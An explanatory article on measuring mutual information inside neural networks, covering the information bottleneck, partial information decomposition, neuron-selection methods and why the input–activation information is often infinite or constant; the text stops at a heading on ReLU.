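# Measuring mutual information in parts of a neural network: the information bottleneck applied to circuits

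## What is mutual information, and why measure it inside a network?

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon defined it in 1948 while studying communication, and statisticians, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have since adopted it. In a trained neural network, it can measure how many bits a part of the network carries about the input and how many it carries about the correct answer. The information bottleneck, a method from 1999, combines these two numbers into a standard by which a good part keeps the information the answer requires and discards the rest.

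This kind of work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's internal computations instead of testing only its behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe information theory as a common way to quantify what internal components encode. They add that such measurements do not by themselves establish causes.

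### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of computations. An input X, such as an image or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the previous layer, and the last layer produces the network's output, Ŷ. We use a separate symbol, Y, for the correct answer because networks make mistakes, and a component can carry a lot of information about Ŷ but little about Y.

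The smallest unit is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for those inputs. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a neuron will respond to. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, so inspecting a few examples is a poor guide to what a neuron encodes.

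Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers exchange information through it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, a standard layer changes the stream only by addition:

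new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The stream at any depth therefore equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything that the components up to that point have added.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at every position it can draw on (in most language models, the current token and those before it). These comparisons produce weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to mix a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can study each head separately. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, works on one position at a time.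 It expands the stream's vector into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies the nonlinear function and projects the result back. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across the text, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

Here, a component is any part of a network whose activations can be recorded, whether a neuron, a head, a layer or a set of these. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that accounts for the network's behaviour on one task. These connections can span many layers because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, the additive stream lets any component influence any later one. In the well-known induction circuit, two attention heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated pattern. When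 a token recurs, they raise the probability of whatever followed it the first time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a circuit more strictly, requiring its variables to suffice to reproduce the behaviour "under specified interventions". The interventions must be specified because whether a subgraph suffices depends on what the experimenter does to the rest of the network.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

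An ordinary network's activation on a single fixed input is a fixed number, so any uncertainty comes from the choice of input. If we draw inputs at random from a dataset, the activation T and the correct answer Y both vary from draw to draw, so we can treat them as random variables.

The entropy of a variable measures its average uncertainty:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. In their *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, Timme and Lapish (2018) suggest thinking of bits as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out a variable's value.

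Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once T is known:

H(Y|T) = Σ p(t) H(Y|T = t)

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

There is an equivalent definition through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(t,y) and the product p(t)p(y), which is what the joint distribution would be if T and Y were independent. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so T carries as much information about Y as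 Y does about T.

Suppose Y is a fair coin, and a neuron with only two possible activations, 0 and 1, matches the coin 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. The joint probabilities are:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| T = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before anyone looks at the neuron, the uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. After seeing the activation, an observer faces a 90/10 bet whichever value came up. The entropy of a two-way bet with probabilities p and 1 − p has its own symbol, h(p), and here

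h(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

so that I(T;Y) = 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits. The KL formula leads to the same place: each matching cell contributes 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), each mismatching cell contributes 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), and the four terms add up to 0.53.

So a neuron that is right nine times in ten carries only about half of the available bit. Mutual information falls quickly as agreement drops from 100%. For Timme and Lapish's example of two linked coins that match 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.28 bits, so a drop of ten percentage points in agreement removes nearly half the information. A neuron that matches the coin only 10% of the time also carries 0.53 bits, because an observer can reverse its reading. Mutual information measures how far one variable determines the other, not whether they tend to match or differ. Timme and Lapish similarly warn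 that finding 0.05 bits between two brain cells does not show whether one excites or inhibits the other.

### What processing does to information

Two properties make mutual information a natural fit for layered networks. The data-processing inequality states that processing a variable cannot increase its information about anything else. If T′ depends on Y only through T, then

I(T′;Y) ≤ I(T;Y)

T′ depends on Y only through T, so T and T′ together carry no more information about Y than T does alone, and T′ by itself cannot carry more than the two together. Suppose a second, noisy neuron copies the neuron from the example correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the coin. The copy matches the coin 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits about it. A later layer that receives only this copy cannot recover the original neuron's 0.53 bits.

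Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, applied the inequality to a whole network. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the successive layers, then information about the input and information about the correct answer can both only fall, or stay level, with depth:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

The ordering holds only if each stage gets everything it uses from the stage before. In a transformer, the complete residual stream across all positions meets this condition, but a sequence of attention heads does not, because the stream carries information around every head.

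The other property is invariance. Applying an invertible map to T, one that a second map can undo, leaves I(T;Y) unchanged, because by the data-processing inequality neither map can add information. For continuous variables, this also follows from the formula, as *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding* (2018) shows for models of smell. A smooth invertible map rescales the joint density and the product of the separate densities by the same factor, which cancels inside the logarithm.

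Mutual information therefore stays the same if we multiply every activation by ten, reorder the neurons or rotate the space they span. This is useful in a transformer, where the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we rotated the stream and all the matrices that interact with it, the model would behave exactly as before. A measure that changed under such a rotation would partly reflect the arbitrary choice of coordinates.

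The two properties together can also reveal a layer that does nothing useful. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained small networks whose neurons take only the values 0 and 1. In one of them, the last hidden layer's information about the input rose during training towards that of the layer before it. If two successive layers in such a network have equal information about the input, the map between them must be invertible, so the later layer only relabels the patterns it receives, perhaps by shuffling their bits. Nothnagel and Geiger called this only a suspicion, which one would have to confirm by looking at the activations.

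### The information bottleneck

Mutual information alone is not enough to judge whether a representation is good. A perfect copy of the input keeps all of the input's information about the answer, but also a great deal that is irrelevant to it. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses speech as an example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, but keeps all the information about which words the speaker used. The transcript is the better summary when only the words matter, but a bad one for identifying the speaker.

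Earlier theories of lossy compression required the user to say beforehand which errors matter. MP3 files, an example that Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, use to introduce the subject, save space by discarding frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and somebody had to know which frequencies those were. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek let a second variable, Y, settle the matter: whatever helps to predict Y is relevant. Their method looks for a bottleneck variable T, computed from X, possibly with some randomness, that minimises

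I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

Here I(X;T) is the number of bits T keeps about the input, which we want to be small, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits it keeps about the target, which we want to be large. Since T depends on Y only through X, I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;Y). The user chooses β, which sets the relative weight of the two terms.

A simple example shows what β does. Let X be two independent fair coin flips, A and B, and let Y = A. The table gives the objective's value (lower is better) for four candidate bottlenecks.

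| T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

With β at 0.5, the best choice is to keep nothing. The same holds for any β up to 1, because T cannot hold more bits about Y than it holds about X, so β times the bits about Y never exceeds the bits about X. A T that maps every input to a single point is then optimal. With β at 2, keeping A improves the result, but keeping B never does, however large β becomes. Tishby and colleagues note that the method moves towards arbitrarily detailed representations as β grows without limit. Even then, only detail that bears on Y is worth keeping. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, describe the limiting solution, in which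 two inputs share a value of T if and only if they imply the same probabilities for Y.

They also made a criticism that still applies. At a given β, the method gives up 1/β bits of prediction for each bit of description it saves, and both this fixed rate and the value of β are ad hoc choices. That may be acceptable for compressing files, but it is harder to justify when the aim is to describe the structure of a process that already exists, such as a trained network.

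Tishby, Pereira and Bialek used the objective to search for the best T. A researcher with a trained network already has the components, and usually uses the same two quantities, I(X;T) and I(T;Y), to judge them. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did this with entire layers, and Conklin and colleagues do it with entire language models. Others build the trade-off into training. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026), for instance, penalizes communication between image patches while training an image-processing transformer, so researchers can see which attention heads become active first as more communication is allowed.

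### Why interpretability researchers want such a number

Mutual information is appealing partly because it is measured in bits, and a bit means the same thing for a neuron as for a layer. Bits also have a practical interpretation through their links to coding, prediction and statistical decisions. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) cites these links, along with the invariance described above, as reasons information measures remain attractive for analysing networks. Mutual information also accounts for how often a blind guess would succeed, while an accuracy of 90% can be impressive or trivial depending on that rate.

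Mutual information also makes no assumption about how a component encodes information. Suppose a neuron outputs −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and Y records whether the output differs from zero. The correlation between the neuron's output and Y is zero, so a straight-line fit would find no relationship. But their mutual information is 1 bit, which is all the information in Y, because the output determines Y. Nobody knows beforehand how a trained network encodes information, so a measure that detects every form of dependence is less likely to miss a relationship.

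Finally, mutual information lets us compare different kinds of network parts. A single neuron, an attention head with 128 dimensions and a circuit spread over several layors have no natural common scale as vectors, but we can measure how many bits each carries about the same Y, and the result always lies between zero and H(Y). Each of these advantages has drawbacks, and for ordinary networks I(X;T) can even be infinite or constant.

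## How can part of a network be treated as a bottleneck?

The information bottleneck judges a random variable, but a trained network contains only weights and produces, for each input, a list of numbers. To turn part of it into a random variable, a researcher chooses a distribution of inputs, a set S of components, a token position or image location, and the point in the computation at which to record. The network then assigns one joint activation to every input:

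T_S = f_S(X)

where f_S is the computation that leads from the input to the recorded numbers. The probability that T_S takes a particular value t is the total probability of all inputs x with f_S(x) = t. Each of the four choices changes what the resulting number of bits means.

### The choices behind T_S

The first step is to choose the inputs, because they supply all the randomness. A neuron that responds only to French words is constant on English text, so it carries zero bits there. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022), a method for finding the neurons behind a classifier's predictions, records activations only on inputs from one class. The class then has zero entropy, so no component can carry information about it. The method instead uses the strength of the network's output for that class as the target, because it still varies.

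A language model computes an activation at every token position, so a researcher can record only the last position, join all positions into one long vector, or pool them, treating each token as a separate draw. Pooling makes the position random. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 at the first of four positions and 0 at the others, whatever the text. Its output at any fixed position is constant and carries no information, but the pooled outputs have an entropy of 0.81 bits, all of it about position and none about the text. Image networks require a similar choice, because a convolutional layer applies each of its filters at many locations. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) treat every filter at every location as a separate variable, which gives up to 2,048 variables in one layer. Averaging each filter over locations would give far fewer variables but lose most of the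 information about where in the image a pattern occurs.

Even for a single neuron, the measured information can depend on whether the recording is made before or after the nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y records whether its absolute value is 1 or 2. Before the nonlinearity, the neuron carries 1 bit about Y. If the nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, half of the inputs produce a 0, which leaves Y completely uncertain, so the neuron then carries only 0.5 bits. The earlier recording therefore includes information that the neuron computed but did not pass on.

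For an attention head, a researcher can record the mixture of value vectors, the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, or the stream after the addition. The head's vector carries as much information as the mixture if the matrix between them maps different mixtures to different vectors. The stream also includes the contributions of all earlier components, so it may carry information that is not in the head's vector. It may also carry less information than that vector, for instance if the stream already contains the vector's exact opposite, so the two cancel.

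Researchers also choose whether to reduce a vector to a simpler summary, and they often do. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 100 tokens per prompt and recorded the length (L2 norm) of every head's output at each token. A head that writes one vector for "yes" and the opposite vector for "no" carries 1 bit about the answer, but both vectors have the same length, so the recorded number carries none. Their data therefore show how strongly each head is active at each token, but much less about what it writes.

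### Information about which output?

T_S can carry very different amounts of information about the correct label Y, the network's own output Ŷ, and the activation of a later component. Suppose Y is a fair coin and the network's answer matches it 90% of the time, like the neuron in the earlier coin example. A component identical to Ŷ carries 1 bit about the network's answer but only 0.53 bits about the label. The two numbers swap for a component identical to Y, which contains all the information needed for the task even though the network does not fully use it.

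The label is the natural target for testing whether task information is available at some point in the network. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) use the label in the experiments described below, from *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*. The network's output, Ŷ, is the better target for explaining the network's behaviour, because an explanation has to cover its mistakes too. Ŷ can be the chosen answer, the probabilities of all answers, or the raw score of one answer. The chosen answer is a function of the probabilities, so by the data-processing inequality no component can carry more information about the chosen answer than about the probabilities.

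A later component is a useful target for studying a connection inside a circuit. For example, *Explaining Representation by Mutual Information* (Gu, 2021) compares an early block of an image network with a layer near its end. The information measured this way need not be relevant to the task. If both the block and the layer encode the background colour, that information counts as much as information about the object.

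### Why a subset differs from a whole layer

Let T be a complete layer of a network in which no connection skips a layer. The network computes its output from T alone, so the variables form a chain, X → T → Ŷ. Once T is known, the input says nothing more about the output:

I(X;Ŷ|T) = 0

T is a literal bottleneck because everything that reaches the output passes through it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's ordering of layers relies on this property.

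A subset of the layer leaves other paths open. The output depends on T_S and also on the neurons outside S, so X → T_S → Ŷ is generally not a chain. The information that bypasses S has a simple formula. In an ordinary network the input determines the output, hence H(Ŷ|X) = 0 and

I(X;Ŷ|T_S) = H(Ŷ|T_S)

The uncertainty that remains about the output after reading S equals the information about the output that is missing from S. If the output is one of two equally likely values, it has 1 bit of entropy, so if T_S carries 0.53 bits about it, the other 0.47 bits must come from elsewhere. Even a full layer of attention heads has this gap, because the residual stream bypasses the layer.

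The bound I(T_S;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) holds for any S, because T_S is still a function of the input. But the ordering by depth can fail. Suppose the input is two independent fair coin flips, A and B, and the label is A. One first-layer neuron copies B, another copies A, and a second-layer neuron copies the one that holds A. A researcher who records only the B neuron and the second-layer neuron will find 0 bits of information about the label in the former and 1 bit in the latter. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the bit reached the second layer through a first-layer neuron outside the chosen set.

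A subset can also leave no gap and still play no part in producing the output. If two neurons hold identical copies of a bit and the network computes its output from only one of them, the unused copy still predicts the output perfectly. The chain X → T_S → Ŷ then holds statistically for the unused neuron, even though no connection leads from it to the output. Finding out which copy the network uses requires an intervention such as ablation.

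### Why single-neuron scores do not add up

Scoring every neuron separately and keeping the best can produce a poor choice of S. Suppose neurons A and B are independent fair coins and the label is A xor B, which equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. Knowing only A leaves the label equally likely to be 0 or 1, because it still depends on B. Each neuron alone therefore carries 0 bits about the label, even though the pair determines it. If both neurons are instead copies of the label, each scores highly, but the second adds no information to the first.

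| | Neuron 1 alone | Neuron 2 alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A xor B | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two copies of Y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Information that appears only when several neurons are read together is synergy, and information available from each of several neurons is redundancy. Adding up single-neuron scores misses synergy and counts redundancy twice. The chain rule of mutual information gives the correct sum:

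I(T₁,T₂;Y) = I(T₁;Y) + I(T₂;Y|T₁)

The last term is the information neuron 2 adds when neuron 1 is already known. It is 1 bit for the xor pair and 0 bits for the copies. However, the rule does not give each neuron a fixed score, because whichever copy comes first gets the whole bit.

Testing pairs can also miss information. If the label is the xor of three coins, each neuron and each pair carries 0 bits about it, and only the full triple carries the 1 bit. To miss nothing, a researcher would have to test every non-empty subset, and n units have 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Ten attention heads have 1,023 such subsets. The smallest version of GPT-2, an older language model that researchers often use for such work, has 144 heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Even sets of exactly ten heads number about 770 trillion.

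The bottleneck objective from 1999 makes the search problem concrete. When activations take a limited number of values, the input determines T_S and I(X;T_S) is simply the entropy H(T_S), so the objective becomes

H(T_S) − β I(T_S;Y)

With β = 3, where lower scores are better, choosing nothing scores 0, choosing both xor neurons scores 2 − 3 = −1, and choosing either A or B alone scores 1. A search that starts from the empty set and adds one neuron at a time therefore stops immediately, while one that starts from the full set and removes neurons keeps the pair. For the two copies, one neuron scores 1 − 3 = −2, and so do both together, since the duplicate adds no entropy. Because the objective's penalty depends on bits rather than the number of components, a researcher who wants a small circuit needs a separate penalty on its size.

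Something like the xor case also occurs in language models. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examines ten GPT-2 heads on a task where the model must name the right person at the end of a sentence. Three of the heads had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed in pairs. The experiment measured changes in the output score rather than information in bits.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

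Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, tries to measure redundancy and synergy separately. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate the distinction with two letters. If one contains an encrypted message and the other the key, the message is synergistic. If both contain the same plain text, it is redundant. For two neurons, PID divides their information about Y into a redundant part R, a part unique to each neuron, U₁ and U₂, and a synergistic part Q:

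I(T₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(T₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + Q

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information, so there are three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the two single-neuron equations from the joint one gives Q − R, so mutual information determines the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the amount of either. A difference of zero could mean that both are absent or that both are large.

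Completing the decomposition requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. Much of the dispute concerns a simple case in which neurons T₁ and T₂ are independent fair coins and Y is the pair of them. Each neuron carries 1 bit about Y, and together they carry 2. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns 1 bit of redundancy here, because it compares how much information the neurons carry without checking whether it is the same information. Since the coins are independent, it seems more natural to call both bits unique.

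There is an argument for some redundancy even so. Y has four possible values, and relabelling them A, B, C and D should not matter. Each coin rules out two of the four, and one value is always ruled out by both. Learning that this value is impossible is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, and the "shared exclusions" measure used by Ehrlich and colleagues counts this as redundant. All three answers satisfy the equations:

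| Redundancy measure | R | U₁ | U₂ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Any that gives independent coins no redundancy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed approaches, with no consensus on the best. A better definition may not settle the disagreement, because some of the desired properties conflict. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the parts of a PID cannot always be non-negative, unaffected by relabelling and consistent with a chain rule for the target. Mutual information has all three properties. Under the chain rule, information about a pair (Y₁,Y₂) equals information about Y₁ plus information about Y₂ given Y₁. Any PID used to measure synergy therefore lacks at least one of these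 properties.

PID also quickly becomes unmanageable as neurons are added. With three neurons, some parts are mixed, such as information available either from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together. The number of parts soon far exceeds the number of equations that mutual information provides.

| Neurons | Equations | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
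| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

This is why studies of large models usually analyze only pairs of components. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives this as the reason Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues decomposed every pair of heads and averaged the results for each head. Analyzing pairs cannot detect information that requires three heads at once, as in the three-way xor.

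### What PID found in image classifiers

Ehrlich and colleagues designed networks small enough for a full decomposition. Their main network classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. It narrows from 784 pixels to three successive layers of five neurons each, followed by ten output neurons. Each neuron can take only eight values during both training and analysis, so the mutual information is finite and describes the network that actually runs. They trained 20 copies from different random starting weights, and these reached about 95% accuracy on new images.

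They summarised the thousands of parts in one number, the representational complexity:

C = Σ (bits in the part × fewest neurons that reveal it) / I(T;Y)

The sum runs over all parts of the information that the layer carries about the true label. C is the average number of neurons one must read together to obtain one part. It equals 1 if each part can be read from a single neuron, and it cannot exceed the number of neurons in the layer. For example, C is 1 when each of four labels has its own neuron that is on only for that label. C is 1.89 when the label is the xor of two eight-level neurons, each split into "high" and "low".

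In the digit networks, C fell during training and was lower in the later five-neuron layers than in the earlier ones. The networks might have been imitating their output layer, where each digit has its own neuron and C is 1. To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues trained others to output the digit as a four-bit binary number. C in the hidden layers still ended up below the output layer's value of 1.46. In ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, C stayed level for about ten passes through the data, then fell towards its minimum of 1. These networks reached 99.9% accuracy on the training set but only 69% on new photographs.

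The input distribution affected C too. Late in training, C was higher on new digit images than on the training images. The gap was much wider with randomly assigned labels, which the network could only memorise.

The absolute values of these results clearly depend on the chosen definition of redundancy. In another toy example from Ehrlich and colleagues, two pairs of duplicate neurons encode a two-bit label and C is 1.21. This is equivalent to the two-coin case, because duplicates do not change the fewest neurons needed. C would be 1.5 with Williams and Beer's measure, and 1 with a measure that assigns no redundancy to independent coins. The trends are also less certain than they look. Ehrlich and colleagues tried a related measure by Reing and co-authors, based on ordinary conditional entropies, which fell only early in training and showed no consistent decline from layer to layer.

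Wider layers need a shortcut, such as sampling five neurons at random. Sampling can underestimate complexity because it misses synergy among more than five neurons. It can also overestimate complexity, because information that seems to require two sampled neurons may be available from a single neuron outside the sample. A sounder method joins neurons into groups of d and treats each group as one variable. The true complexity then lies between the grouped value and d times that value. This range is informative for pairs, and C again fell during training in a ten-neuron layer. The range would be too wide to be of much use for groups of a hundred.

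Gutknecht and colleagues avoid the dispute over definitions by computing only averages that every PID must agree on. The average degree of redundancy is the sum of the single-neuron scores divided by the joint information:

r̄ = Σ I(T_i;Y) / I(T;Y)

The average degree of redundancy, r̄, is the number of individual neurons from which one can read an average piece of the information. The average degree of vulnerability, v̄, replaces each single-neuron score with the information that the neuron adds when all the others are known, and so counts the neurons that are indispensable to an average piece. Three neurons that each copy the label give r̄ = 3 and v̄ = 0, while three neurons whose xor is the label give r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 3.

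Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers of the same kind. At the end of training, both deeper five-neuron layers had higher redundancy than the first one in every run, and vulnerability fell during training in every layer. In the Bernstein Network's *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), Ehrlich describes the neurons as becoming "specialised" towards the output. A complexity near 1 fits that description, but it also fits a layer in which many neurons repeat the same information. Gutknecht and colleagues refine the earlier finding by showing that such repetition grows.

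Averages can still hide synergy and redundancy. Suppose the first bit of a two-bit label is the xor of neurons 1 and 2, and neurons 3 and 4 each hold a copy of the second bit. The whole set has r̄ = 1 and v̄ = 1, the same as a layer in which each bit is encoded by only one neuron. Only measuring the two pairs separately reveals the synergy in the first and the redundancy in the second.

### Selecting critical neurons

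PID describes a set that someone has already chosen. Vu and colleagues use mutual information to choose the set. They treat the joint activation of any subset of a layer's neurons as a random variable and work backwards from the output neuron of the class under study. In the last hidden layer, they look for the subset with the most information about that output neuron. In the layer before, they look for the subset with the most information about the neurons just selected, and so on:

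S_l = the subset S of layer l that maximises I(T_S; T_S_{l+1})

where S_{l+1} is the selection in the next layer. A limit on complexity is necessary because adding neurons never reduces mutual information, so without one the full layer would always be among the winners.

Ideally, the chosen neurons form a Markov blanket, the smallest set in a layer that makes the layer's other neurons irrelevant to the target. In the xor example, the blanket contains both neurons, although each scores zero alone. If a neuron in the blanket has an exact copy, either one makes the other irrelevant, so two equally small blankets exist. Vu and colleagues assume conditions that make the blanket unique, and exact copies violate those conditions.

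Finding the best subsets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Vu and colleagues prove that, at every layer, the ideal selection contains the Markov blanket of the output neuron. They can therefore search each layer directly for neurons relevant to the output, without first solving the later layers. They do this with knockoffs, a statistical method that creates an artificial counterpart of each neuron, with the same statistical relations to the other neurons but no link of its own to the output. The method selects a neuron only if its importance score is sufficiently higher than its counterpart's. This limits the expected share of irrelevant neurons in the selection, but not the number of relevant neurons missed, so a method that scores neurons one by one could still miss an xor pair.

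The researchers tested the method on a network whose inner workings they could partly predict. They trained a small image network to recognise the ten digits, then retrained it to say only whether a digit is even or odd. If it still distinguished the digits internally, its activations for "odd" should fall into five groups, one for each odd digit. They sorted the selected neurons' activations into clusters and measured the entropy of the digit given the cluster, which was lowest with five clusters. Networks trained on even and odd from the start did not show the same grouping. The number of groups was less distinct with a larger network and colour photographs.

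The clusters can help separate more reliable predictions from less reliable ones in practice. In CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, 60.6% of the positive predictions were correct, but the figure was 36.7% in one cluster of 150 images and 91.3% in another of 180. Vu and colleagues interpret such clusters as different mechanisms behind the same prediction. The digit experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that the selected neurons retain information about digit identity. The retrained network might keep that information without using it to decide between even and odd. Vu and colleagues also added noise to the selected neurons, which usually reduced accuracy more than adding noise to neurons chosen by other methods.

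### Recorded and learned bottlenecks

A circuit can be called a bottleneck in two senses. In the first, which covers the work described so far, the network runs unchanged and the researcher records T_S, the activations of a particular set of components. I(X;T_S) and I(T_S;Y) are then measured on activations that occur in normal operation, even when an algorithm proposes the set, as in NeuCEPT.

The alternative is to modify the network by adding learned restrictions on what its components can pass on. Gu freezes a trained image network and inserts a module that learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The training loss penalises both lost performance and the information that the features supply to a later layer. Features with a mask near zero are candidates for removal. The mask alone is a poor measure of information, because multiplying an activation by 0.5 can be reversed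 and so removes no information. Other methods add random noise, which does remove information.

Suppose a neuron's activation always equals the result of a fair coin toss, so it carries 1 bit about the coin. If an experimenter modifies the network so that it randomly flips the neuron's value 10% of the time, the noisy value carries 0.53 bits. The smaller number measures how much information the experimenter let through, and the modified network's performance shows whether that was enough.

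Learned bottlenecks can also close the paths that a recorded subset leaves open. If the modified network blocks or corrupts every path around the selected components, any information about the input that remains in its output must have passed through them. The chain then holds, but it ends in the modified network's output, which may differ from Ŷ.

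## Why is the information between input and activations often infinite or constant?

In an ordinary network, the input determines every activation, so I(X;T), the compression term of the bottleneck objective, equals the entropy H(T). This entropy is usually infinite if the inputs vary continuously, and usually equals H(X) if they come from a finite dataset, regardless of which component is measured or whether the network has been trained.

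### Continuous inputs

Suppose X is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and a neuron outputs T = tanh(X). Because tanh is strictly increasing, anyone who knows T exactly can work out X exactly. The first ten binary digits of X are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so T carries at least 10 bits about X. The same reasoning works for any number of digits, so I(X;T) is infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that I(X;T) is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights. Their proof assumes that the input has a continuous probability density and that the activation function is either smooth and always rising, such as tanh, or a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. "Almost every" means that the exceptions take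 up no volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line takes up no area. I(T;Y) stays finite because it cannot exceed H(Y), so the bottleneck objective I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) is infinite for any β.

Infinity is the correct value here, so a better algorithm would not help. Amjad and Geiger conclude that a finite estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the true mutual information.

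### One neuron can hold a whole dataset

Researchers often avoid infinite values by treating the dataset as the full distribution of inputs. For N distinct, equally likely inputs, H(X) = log₂ N, which is 12 bits for 4,096 inputs. This is the most information any component can carry about the input, and almost all components carry exactly this amount.

A neuron with twelve binary inputs and weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2,048 produces a different sum for each of the 4,096 input patterns, so it carries all 12 bits. If all twelve weights equal 1, the sum only counts the ones in the input, so it has 13 possible values and an entropy of 2.84 bits. But a tiny random change to each of these equal weights makes all 4,096 sums different again, which raises the information to 12 bits even though the neuron's output hardly changes.

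The general argument is short. Two inputs x and x′ give a neuron the same weighted sum only if

w · (x − x′) = 0

where w is the list of weights. For each pair of inputs, the weights that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with no volume. The 4,096 inputs make about 8.4 million pairs, and weights drawn from a continuous distribution miss all of these surfaces with probability one. A strictly rising function such as tanh then keeps the different sums apart.

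A single neuron of this kind formally contains the whole input, including everything in it that is informative about the label, so I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) even if the neuron's weights are random. Every non-empty set S of such neurons gets the same bottleneck score, 12 − βI(X;Y), so the objective can't be used to choose between these sets. Each neuron also makes all the others redundant. Ehrlich and colleagues' digit classifiers avoided this because their neurons could take only eight values.

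The objective is no more useful for training. Amjad and Geiger point out that I(X;T) can change only when two inputs with different activations begin to share one, or the reverse. Otherwise it is constant, so its gradient is zero and gradient-based training cannot optimize it.

### What changes with ReLU

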